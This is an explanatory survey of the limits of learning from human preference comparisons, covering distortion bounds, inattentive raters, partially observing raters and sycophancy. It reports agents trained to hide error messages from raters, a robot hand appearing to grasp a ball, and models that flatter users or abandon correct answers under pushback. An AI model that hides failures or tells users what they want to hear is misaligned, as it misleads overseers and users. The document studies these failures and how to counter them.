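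The aim is to maximize average utility. A method's distortion is the best achievable average divided by the average that the method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee less than

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

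If users pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. In the worst case, every method achieves less than half of the achievable average utility, however many users provide data.

The proof extends the two-worlds argument to many worlds, each with a different best answer. Suppose about 19% of users give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 81% give A 0 and every other answer 0.1. A has the highest average utility, 0.19 against 0.08 for each of the others. But when users compare A with another answer, the small group picks A 99% of the time and the large group picks the other answer 61% of the time, so the overall result is an even split. Comparisons between any two of the other answers also split evenly. The data are therefore fair coin flips whichever answer is best, so a method can only guess, and with many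 answers it will almost always guess wrong.

The information disappears because choice probabilities don't rise in proportion to utility. The small group's preference is ten times as strong as the large group's, but it moves each person's choice probability only about four times as far from 50%. If users instead voted for a single answer with probability equal to its utility, the average utilities could be estimated from the vote counts.

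Treating average utility as the true reward is itself an assumption. Someone who thinks an answer should satisfy as many users as possible would prefer any of the others to A, and the comparisons can't show which standard is right either.

#### What standard methods lose on the same data

The bound measures missing information, so methods that do worse than the bound on the same comparisons are using the information poorly. Gölz and colleagues show that one method, Nash learning from human feedback, matches the bound exactly. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, and it doesn't need a single reward that explains everyone's choices. That is an advantage because pooled preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single reward fits such preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) discuss this problem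 in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

The usual approach of fitting one reward model and optimizing against it does worse. With no KL budget and at least three answers, its distortion always exceeds the bound, and for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the bound. It is at most the square of the bound, which is about 5.5 when β is 4.6. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

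A KL budget can make the loss far greater. The proof uses a population like this one, with β = 10. Two users in 10,000 give answer Y a utility of 1 and the other answers 0. Everyone else gives Z a utility of 1, X 0.1 and Y 0. X's average utility is about 500 times Y's, and X wins 73% of their direct comparisons. But suppose that almost all the comparisons involve Z. X beats Z about 2.2 times in 10,000, and Y beats Z about 2.5 times. No single reward fits all three results, so the reward model fits the common comparisons and scores Y above X.

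This matters only when the base policy almost never gives answer Z and the KL budget is too small to change that. The only practical options are then X and Y. Optimization puts nearly all the probability on Y and gets about 1/500 of the achievable utility. At β = 10 the bound for every method is about 5, so most of this loss comes from the algorithm. Nash learning would use the direct comparisons and choose X.

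Gölz and colleagues prove that the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β in this setting. If the distribution of comparison pairs favours some pairings over others, the distortion has no limit. The examples in these proofs rely on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the base policy gives. Developers often have people compare the base policy's own answers, and it is an open question whether exponential distortion can occur in that case. The theorems show that the standard method can waste a great deal of information, but not how much it wastes in practice.

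#### More than one comparison per person

Different data can remove the loss that the bound describes, but a better algorithm alone can't. Suppose each user in the first example makes two comparisons, and the developer records that both came from the same person. If a user's two choices are related only through that user's preferences, A wins both of its comparisons about 31% of the time. Any other answer wins both 25% of the time, so the developer can identify A. The bound therefore applies to every method only when each user makes one comparison. When users make more, Gölz and colleagues prove it only for methods that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other answer. These include Nash learning and the standard method, so developers would also need another algorithm to benefit from the extra information.

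Knowing something about each user can also help. If an account setting showed which group each user belonged to, the system could give A to the 19% and another answer to the rest. This would raise average utility from 0.19 with the best single answer to about 0.27. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that does this for many overlapping groups at once, with one comparison per user. When almost everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the KL budget allows, that group's distortion approaches 1.

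They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The method received only one simulated comparison per person, and they used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which draws from the same mix of coffees for everyone. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when group labels carry no information about what people want, the original bound again applies to every method.

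## Differences that raters do not see

In the examples so far, people knew what they were choosing between, even if they chose badly. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers often doesn't. One answer may cite a source that doesn't exist, and a rater with two minutes per comparison may never find out. Xing describes such raters with a formula that adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (true reward of A − true reward of B)

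The log odds are the logarithm of A's chance divided by B's, so zero means an even split. Attention is the weight that the true difference in quality gets in the choice, so when it is 0, quality has no effect. The default is a pull towards one answer for a reason other than quality, such as its format or its place on the screen. With attention at 1 and no default, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

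The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it seems worth the effort. The formula sets attention to one divided by the cost of information, so attention is low where checking is hard. Xing derives the formula exactly only for a special case and otherwise assumes it.

### What an even split can mean

Suppose raters split evenly between A and B. At least three explanations fit.

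| Explanation | Default | Attention | True reward of A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answers are equally good | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but raters missed it | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B is much better, but raters barely noticed and liked A's format | 1 | 0.2 | −5 |

A standard reward model treats all three as the first. This mistake matters because raters are most likely to miss subtle errors and hidden risks.

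Labels alone can't correct for differences that raters don't see. Xing proves that any true rewards and any levels of attention can exactly fit any set of choice frequencies, given the right defaults. If we assume that there are no defaults and that attention isn't zero, we can tell from the labels which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much. A choice frequency of 73% could come from a reward gap of 1 with attention at 1, or a gap of 10 with attention at 0.1. When nobody knows the raters' attention and defaults, a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not supply the missing information.

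A different labeling procedure can supply some of the missing information. If raters see each pair in both orders, a preference for the first position cancels out when we average the two log odds, but a preference for a certain style doesn't, because the style stays with the answer in either order. Suppose attention is 0.5 everywhere and raters give confident answers a bonus of 0.8. A correct but plain answer that is one point better than a confident rival then has log odds of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so raters choose it 43% of the time. The reward model learns half the true reward plus 0.8 for confidence. It fits the labels perfectly, so checking its fit would not expose the problem. A bonus for agreeing with the user would work the same way.

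### The price of low attention

Suppose we know the attention, there is no default, and we only want to know which of two answers is better. Xing puts these assumptions into the two-world bound derived earlier. If the error rate must be at most a whichever answer is better, the number of labels must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2a)² / (attention² × gap²)

With a gap of 1 and a 5% error rate, the minimum is about 3 labels when attention is 1, 324 when it is 0.1, and 32,400 when it is 0.01. When attention is 0, no number of labels is enough. A majority vote needs more than the minimum, about 1,080 labels when attention is 0.1.

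The bound depends only on the product of attention and gap, so a gap of 0.1 that raters see clearly is as hard to detect as a gap of 1 that they mostly miss. But getting the first one wrong is only a tenth as bad. Developers can therefore leave real near-ties unresolved with little harm, and Xing advises them to be most suspicious of even splits on pairs that matter for safety.

Because the bound depends on the square of attention, better conditions for raters can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Raising attention from 0.1 to 0.5, perhaps by giving raters more time or a tool for checking citations, lowers the minimum from 324 labels to 13. Careful labels would then cost less in total, even at 20 times the price per label.

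Choosing comparisons carefully cannot make up for raters not seeing a difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label gives the most information about the reward gap when raters are nearly evenly split, which seems a good reason to collect more labels on such pairs. But if raters are evenly split because they pay no attention to the difference, their labels are random and carry no information about the answers.

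### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Low attention can also mislead a reward model even when the majority label for every pair is correct. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, but raters pay far more attention to some pairs than to others. The table shows one version, with the same number of labels for each pair.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Raters who choose the better answer | The reward model's prediction |
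| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. B beats C by a wide margin and A beats C by a narrow one, which suggests that B is better than A. A beats B in the direct comparison, but by too little to outweigh this. No single set of rewards fits all three results, so the fitted rewards are a compromise, and more labels on the same pairs only make the estimate of that compromise more precise.

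Raters' most careful comparisons, those between B and C, cause the error. Without them, the fit would put A 0.4 points ahead of both. If raters paid equally little attention to every pair, the fitted rewards would shrink in proportion and the ranking would stay correct.

Unlike the even split, this failure comes from using information poorly, at least if we assume there are no defaults. A wins both of its comparisons, so any method that respects head-to-head results would choose it, including Nash learning from human feedback, described in the previous section.

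### Evidence from votes and response times

Uneven attention can be detected in the data. When a single set of rewards explains the choices, the log odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero. In the three-answer example, the loop from A to B to C and back to A adds up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2 instead of zero.

Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties from 57,477 comparisons of 64 models and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing calculated the cyclic share, the part of the squared log odds that no single score per model can explain. It is 31% in the three-answer example and was 4.2% in the Arena votes. Chance alone produces some loops, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged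 2.5% across these sets, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2%.

The votes therefore don't fit a single score per model, but the misfit is small. Predicting votes from the best scores loses about 0.0034 bits per vote, and some of that is noise. The evidence for the excess also weakened, to a p-value of 0.06, when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Inattention may not have caused the loops, because pooling votes across many people and prompts can also create them. A share near zero wouldn't have been reassuring either, since a bonus for confident answers creates no loops.

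The second case study uses an experiment with known right answers. The data, which Tavares and coauthors published in 2017, contain 31,854 choices by 25 people who tried to pick which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap could be measured in steps from 0 to 3. Attention, which in this analysis also includes effort and eyesight, varied sixfold between people, from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one step, the lowest value corresponds to choosing correctly 61% of the time and the highest to 94%.

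A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Each extra second looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one extra step in the true gap. This resembles a default, although people may also look longer at a bar they already favour.

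*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that response times cost almost nothing to collect. People already use them to judge how strongly others feel, for instance in bargaining games, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). The link between response time and preference strength is usually explained by the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option, and reaches it sooner when the preference is stronger. In a simple version of this model, raters choose the better answer 95% of the time when the reward gap is 3 and 99% of the time when it is 5. The labels barely distinguish the two cases, but the average response time is about a third shorter when the gap is 5. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds response times most useful for strong preferences.

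Response times can also help a reward model adapt to new people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that must infer a new rater's preferences from a few examples. It proves that labels alone are not always enough for this, and that adding response times removes this limitation if raters follow the drift-diffusion model.

Xing goes further and argues that response time can separate a near-tie from a large gap that raters failed to resolve. The experiment doesn't establish this, because both bars were in full view. Response time is a good measure of how strong a preference is, but it is unlikely to reveal differences that raters missed. In the drift-diffusion model, people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference, so a rater who never notices a false citation should take as long as one who faces a real tie.

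### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can't see a difference that isn't shown on their screen, however carefully they look. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment that used human feedback to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was in front of the ball but not grasping it.

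*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what feedback teaches an AI when raters see only part of what it did. In the paper's model, a rater uses each partial record to form a belief about what happened. The rater then compares two records by their expected reward under that belief, with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In one example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver, worth one point, and then tries to install a program called CUDA. Success earns 10 points, and failure loses 5. The rater reads only the log, and the agent can switch on an option that keeps error messages out of it. A hidden failure loses 6 points, because the rater would object to the hiding. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent averages 3.5 points with error messages on and 3 with them hidden, including the point for the driver.

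A rater who sees a log that ends after the driver cannot tell whether the agent stopped there, for a total of 1 point, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. If the rater finds these equally likely, they value the log at −2. An honest failure has a total of −4, so hiding it looks better by two points. On average, hiding errors appears to earn 4.5 points, so standard training teaches the agent to hide them. With these numbers, training avoids this only if the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely. Lang and colleagues trained agents on feedback from a simulated rater, and the agents' behaviour changed exactly where this calculation predicts.

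Too much suspicion causes a different failure. If the rater assumes that a quiet log means a skipped task, the agent learns to fill the log with detail that the rater doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures are general. Suppose the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best either leads the rater to overestimate it more, gives up true reward to avoid being underestimated, or does both. The theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not help. It also assumes that each state of the computer always looks the same to the rater. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same analysis to agents whose evaluators don't have time to review everything the agents did.

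### Two rewards that give the same feedback

This failure comes partly from poor use of information, because standard training treats the log as if it were everything that happened. A better method would account for the rater's beliefs. But even a method given those beliefs exactly could not determine what the rater wants in the CUDA example.

A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the option to hide errors was on. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks there is a 20% chance the option was on. The rater would then give identical feedback under two different rewards.

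| | True reward | Alternative reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success with error messages on | 10 | 5 |
| Success with error messages hidden | 10 | 30 |
| Visible failure | −5 | −5 |
| Hidden failure | −6 | −6 |
| Value of a log that shows success | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 |
| Average total with error messages on | 3.5 | 1 |
| Average total with error messages hidden | 3 | 13 |

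The rater gives each possible log the same value under both rewards, so no number of comparisons between logs can tell the two rewards apart. Leaving error messages on scores higher under the true reward, but hiding them scores much higher under the alternative. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity changes which policy is best, and Lang and colleagues note that such an ambiguity can make the loss in true reward arbitrarily large.

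An assumption could fill the gap, for instance that the option has no value of its own when the installation succeeds. A different kind of data could also fill it, because raters who saw the agent's commands as well as the log would compare the two kinds of success directly.

### What knowledge of the rater's beliefs restores

In another example, knowing the rater's beliefs is enough. The agent installs Python, which we can assume is worth one point, and may then install NumPy, a Python library worth five more. A successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log, so a log that ends after Python could mean that NumPy was installed or that the agent never tried. A rater who sees this log and thinks NumPy is 90% likely to be installed values it at 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 points. Standard training gives the agent 5.5 points for this log whether or not it tried, and trying risks a visible failure,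 so the agent learns to skip the installation.

A learner that knows the rater's 90% belief can calculate the correct reward for NumPy. Lang and colleagues assume that the rewards of successive states add up, so the learner can use comparisons between logs with visible failures to find that Python is worth one point. Subtracting that point from 5.5 leaves 4.5, and dividing by 0.9 gives the correct five points for NumPy. If the learner wrongly assumed 80%, it would get about 5.6, which is still close. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward whenever the correct beliefs leave no ambiguity.

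They tested the idea in four simulated settings, two for each example. Standard training missed the best policy in all four, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained in the CUDA example it came from.

The simulations gave the learner the rater's exact beliefs, which no developer will have. Real raters don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. Suppose raters care about four features of a piece of code: security holes, syntax errors, simplicity, and whether it does its job. A rater scores four pieces, one of which has a security hole that the rater misses. Since the rater never believes a hole is present, the scores would be the same whether the rater hates security holes or loves them. Scores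 for a thousand more pieces with unnoticed holes would not reveal which is true.

The learner can correct for the unnoticed hole if it has one piece of code with a hole that the rater does notice. Suppose the rater gives this piece −7 and gives 3 to an otherwise identical piece whose hole the rater misses. A security hole is then worth −10 points to this rater, so the learner can lower the second piece's score from 3 to −7, even though the rater still hasn't seen its hole. More generally, the feedback determines the reward if the rater's beliefs about the examples vary enough to account for every combination of features that can occur.

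The correction works only if the learner has information, from a source other than the rater's scores, that the hole exists and that the rater missed it. If the information about the hole is only in the model that wrote the code, developers first need a way to extract it.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the learner have the rater's exact list of features. A richer description of beliefs is enough if it can express every combination of reward and feedback that the true description can. But a richer description may fit more rewards, so ambiguity can return. They suggest building such descriptions from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave the experiments to future work.

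### Does a rater's capacity put a floor under error?

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, makes a broader claim, that the limits of human judgement impose an error that no amount of labelling can remove. The argument treats a person as a communication channel. What the person wants shapes a judgement, the judgement shapes the feedback, and each step passes on a limited amount of information. Let C be the most information that one item of feedback carries, on average, about what the person wants, and suppose that this is equally likely to be any of M targets. If acting on the wrong target costs at least L, then

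average loss ≥ L × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

This is Fano's inequality again, but the number of labels is missing. One yes-or-no label carries at most log 2 of information. With a million possible targets and a loss of 1 for any mistake, the lower bound on the average loss is 0.9, however large the training set.

The number of labels doesn't matter because of how Cao defines the task. The learner acts on a single item of feedback, and each item in the training set concerns a new target. A million earlier labels would concern a million other targets, so the learner can't use them to tell which target applies now. This could describe a chatbot that gets one thumbs-up or thumbs-down from each new user and has to work out what that user wants, but not developers who collect many labels about one fixed goal.

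When the goal is fixed, information about it accumulates across labels. Twenty error-free answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one target from a million. In Xing's version of Fano's inequality, which covers this case, less informative labels raise the number of labels needed but don't impose a minimum error.

Cao also assumes that no action suits more than one target and acknowledges that this needs checking for each task. If a cautious answer would satisfy most users, the floor could be much lower. Cao suggests that once the useful information runs out, further optimization fits the quirks of the feedback, which might explain sycophancy and reward hacking. The theorem is compatible with that explanation but doesn't test it.

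Some floors hold for any number of labels about a fixed goal. They come from the two-worlds argument, not from low capacity, and they apply when two candidates lead to exactly the same labels. This happens when attention is zero or when each log has the same value under two different rewards.

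## Sycophancy

People often prefer answers that agree with them, whether or not those answers are true. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how this preference passes from raters to a reward model and then to the trained language model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's comparisons.

They count an answer as sycophantic when it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and mentions thinking it can but not being sure. Answering yes because of that hint is sycophantic. If the model would have answered yes without the hint, they treat the answer as a factual error, which is a separate problem.

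### From rater bias to a sycophantic model

Suppose the base policy has two equally likely answers to the muscle question, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, which is log odds of 0.5, so under the Bradley–Terry model the reward model scores it half a point higher, say 1 point to 0.5. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited comparisons that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log odds by which raters favour agreement.

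Optimization then turns the reward gap into behaviour. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, let r be its reward, and let s be the strength of optimization, which is one divided by the β that multiplied the KL penalty earlier. For the policy that best solves the training objective,

agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, exp(s × r)) / average of exp(s × r)

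The covariance and the average are both taken over answers from the base policy, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers from that policy tend to have larger values of exp(s × r). At strength 1, exp(s × r) is 2.72 for the agreeing answer and 1.65 for the correction, with an average of 2.18. The average of A × exp(s × r) is 1.36, and the product of the separate averages is 0.5 × 2.18 = 1.09, so the covariance is 0.27. Dividing this by 2.18 gives 0.12, so agreement rises from 50% to 62%.

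At this strength the model agrees exactly as often as the raters chose agreement. Stronger optimization goes well beyond the raters' own preference.

| Optimization strength | Agreement if the base policy agrees 50% of the time | Agreement if the base policy agrees 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% |

The last column shows how much the base policy matters. If the base policy agrees with probability p, the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), which is tiny for a model that almost always gives the correct answer whatever the user believes. Moderate optimization won't make such a model sycophantic, but enough optimization on a biased reward still can.

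Best-of-N can amplify a small bias even faster. In the two-answer example, it returns the agreeing answer unless all N samples are corrections, so agreement is 75% when N is 2 and 94% when N is 4. These figures would be the same if the reward gap were 0.01, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards.

When answers vary more, a developer who checks only the average reward gap can wrongly expect optimization to reduce agreement. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat the correction 62% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and loses 99.9% of the time. The average log odds are 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 6.9 = −0.24, so agreeing answers score lower on average, and very weak optimization makes the model agree slightly less. At strength 1, however, optimization nearly eliminates the absurd answer and makes the plausible ones more common, so agreement rises from 50% to 60%.

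### More labels from the same raters

More comparisons make the estimate of the raters' bias more precise. With 100 labels on the muscle question, the estimated reward gap would usually fall between 0.1 and 0.9, and with 10,000 labels, between 0.46 and 0.54. The estimate never approaches the true difference in quality, because the labels measure what raters choose. A small dataset might even do better by luck. The chance that a majority of labels favours the correction is about 13% with ten labels and practically zero with a thousand.

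Hiring more raters helps only if their biases differ. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that errors caused by stress average out over many labels if stress pushes each rater's judgement in a random direction, but not if poor working conditions push most raters the same way. They offer this shared bias as a hypothesis to test and have no evidence yet that it occurs. The same reasoning applies if most raters prefer responses that agree with them.

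The two-worlds argument applies here because the labels would look the same whether the agreeing answer is really half a point better or is worse but raters like agreement. Varying the user's stated belief can distinguish the two worlds. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters may favour agreement on both sides of the same question. Suppose that when the user thinks muscle turns into fat, raters choose "yes" over "no" with log odds of 0.5. When the user thinks it doesn't, they choose "no" with log odds of 1.5, or 82% of the time. If agreement adds the same bonus in both cases, and the user's belief doesn't change which answer is better, then the bonus is 1 point and "no" is better by 0.5 points. This method needs the same number of labels, but they have to be collected differently.

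The swap cannot remove a mistake that raters share. If most of them believe that muscle turns into fat, they will favour "yes" whatever the user thinks, and the calculation will count their misconception as quality. Shapira and colleagues suspect that such mistakes make sycophancy worse when users rate the answers to their own prompts, since the rater then holds the same belief as the user. They conjecture that independent raters would make reward models less sycophantic, but they haven't tested this.

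### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the reward gap is by taking factual questions with known answers and adding a user who suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. They had language models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, then scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so a larger reward model didn't obviously help.

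They then applied best-of-N to a separate language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on prompts where correction did, as the theory predicts. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy on some questions while increasing it on others. The same language model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

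The 30–40% figure may reflect more than a preference for agreement. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing the models either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and these instructions could also have changed the answers' tone or length. A reward model that favors warm, confident writing would then appear to favor agreement. The best-of-N result is less vulnerable to this problem because the language model wrote those answers without either instruction.

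### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, and leaves all other rewards alone. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement:

penalty = (1 / s) × log(average exp(s × r) of agreeing answers / average exp(s × r) of correcting answers)

If the calculated penalty is negative, none is needed. In the two-answer example the penalty is 0.5 at every strength, so both answers score 0.5 and agreement stays at 50%. This penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that don't increase agreement. It therefore changes the rest of what the model learned as little as possible.

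But the model in the example still endorses the false belief half the time, because the penalty only keeps that rate from rising. The swapped beliefs would allow a stronger adjustment that subtracts the whole 1-point agreement bonus. Correcting the user would then score half a point higher than agreeing, and agreement would fall to 38% at strength 1 and 12% at strength 4.

The penalty requires information that the comparisons don't provide. To apply it, a developer must know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers agree with it. Penalizing all agreement would require less information, but it would also make the model less willing to agree with users who are right.

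Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement, read from a model's internal activations, and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues expect detectors to make mistakes, especially when an answer endorses a belief by what it leaves out. Optimization would then favour answers that agree in ways the detector misses.

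### Sycophancy before preference training

If sycophancy came only from raters' comparisons, models would not show it before being trained on those comparisons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 checkpoints (saved versions) from five families of open models. The checkpoints were taken at successive stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization, and final release.

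The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured the model's lead (the log odds of its own answer against the suggested one) and the push (how much the sentence reduced that lead). A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. With a push of 1.5, a model with a lead of 1 may switch, while a model with a lead of 3 keeps its answer even though the sentence influenced it just as much.

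This distinction explains some of the conflicting results in earlier work. Post-training made models' leads about two to twenty times larger, so they switched less often in response to a claim in the prompt. Someone who counted only switches would conclude that post-training had made the models less sycophantic. But the claims still pushed the models about as hard as before, or harder, and the larger leads also made wrong answers harder to correct.

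Every base model already deferred to claims. Base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and more to a user who insists than to one who hedges. The direction of such differences was the same before and after training in 196 of 200 cases, spanning ten comparisons, five pairs of base and released models, and four datasets. Some of the effect was not deference, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

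The results were different in conversations, where the researchers answered a correct response with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, but every later checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user instead named an alternative answer, the later checkpoints adopted it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Several of them gave up their firmest answers almost as often as their weakest.

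This capitulation was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimization. Preference optimization then reduced it in the Tülu-3 family but increased it further in OLMo-2.

#### What this means for data and algorithms

Yao and colleagues' result is compatible with the covariance formula, although they present it as a challenge to the view that preference training causes sycophancy. Optimization can raise or lower a tendency that the model already has, depending on whether the reward favours it. The opposite changes in Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 would make sense if one model's preference data favoured sycophancy and the other's discouraged it, but Yao and colleagues didn't measure that, so this explanation is a guess. Their result does suggest that raters' comparisons aren't to blame for all sycophancy, because fine-tuning had already added some capitulation, which unbiased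 comparisons would remove only if they also trained against it.

More pretraining text of the same kind probably can't fix a model's deference to users' claims. In ordinary writing, an expert's statement that the answer is B is good evidence that it is B, and a model that predicts text well should use that evidence. The text doesn't show how far developers want an assistant to trust its user, so later training has to teach this.

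The evidence about capitulation is less clear. Qwen2.5's released model resisted a named alternative on about three-quarters of its firmest answers, so training after the base stage doesn't have to produce a model that gives in regardless of how sure it is. But the model families differ in both data and training methods, and the experiment can't show which mattered. Its main tests also used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions and two-turn conversations. Models that reason before answering may behave differently.

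### Feedback that is wrong in some contexts

Raters might judge most answers well and go wrong mainly when a user holds a false belief. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives a lower bound for feedback that is biased in only a subset of contexts. Suppose this subset makes up a share α of all contexts, and consider two worlds whose rewards differ only there. Let γ be the average reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong world, and let ε be how far raters' choices in the subset are from an even split. Labels elsewhere are coin flips. With n labels, every algorithm's worst-case loss is at least

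(γ / 4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε)

Here artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. If the subset contains 5% of contexts and raters there split 55 to 45, κ is about 0.02. The bound then falls to 1% of γ after about 3,200 labels. This bound allows the gap to shrink towards zero as labels accumulate, although the paper's subtitle is *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

This is because, by Gaikwad's definition, raters in the subset favour the truly better answer in the first world and the truly worse answer in the second. If A is better in the first world and B in the second, raters favour A by the same margin in both. The labels are therefore identical, so the two-worlds argument applies. The lower bound still holds, but it is far too optimistic. If the stakes are equal in the two worlds, the worst-case loss is at least half of γ for any n.

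The proof instead calculates κ as if raters favoured A in one world and B in the other. Such raters are right slightly more often than wrong in both worlds. The formula is correct for this case, and more labels do solve the problem.

Gaikwad also considers an oracle, a person or program that can identify the subset. Its benefit depends on which kind of feedback raters give there. If the feedback is weak but honest, the oracle saves much of the labelling. In the example, a majority vote over 921 labels from the subset is enough to reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ, although finding that many relevant contexts means looking through about 18,400. A majority vote over labels from all contexts would need about 368,000 for the same guarantee, because 95% of them would be coin flips. This assumes that the same answer is better throughout the subset.

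If raters in the subset favour the worse answer, a majority vote there would pick the wrong answer with high confidence. Developers can correct this by flipping the labels, but only if they can find the subset and know that its labels are reversed. In this two-world problem, one expert judgement that is certain to be right would settle the matter, but no number of additional ordinary labels would help. Sycophancy is a problem of this kind on questions where raters prefer a pleasing falsehood. A detector for false beliefs helps only when developers also know which answer the evidence supports, or at least that raters lean towards agreement.

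### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

An early remedy was to change the kind of training data. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found that they could reduce sycophancy by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples in which a user's opinion had no connection with the right answer. Each example where the user was wrong was a distinguishing situation, because agreeing and being correct required different answers. The researchers supplied the right answers, so the method didn't depend on raters noticing the user's error.

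The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how preference training can go wrong in a deployed product. OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained of flattery, and described it as "overly flattering or agreeable". In *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*, Roth reports that OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers had found it "slightly off". Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. A thumbs-up is one such signal, and it comes from the person whose belief is in question. More thumbs-ups would not have helped. OpenAI already had a different kind of information in the testers' judgement, but gave it too little weight.

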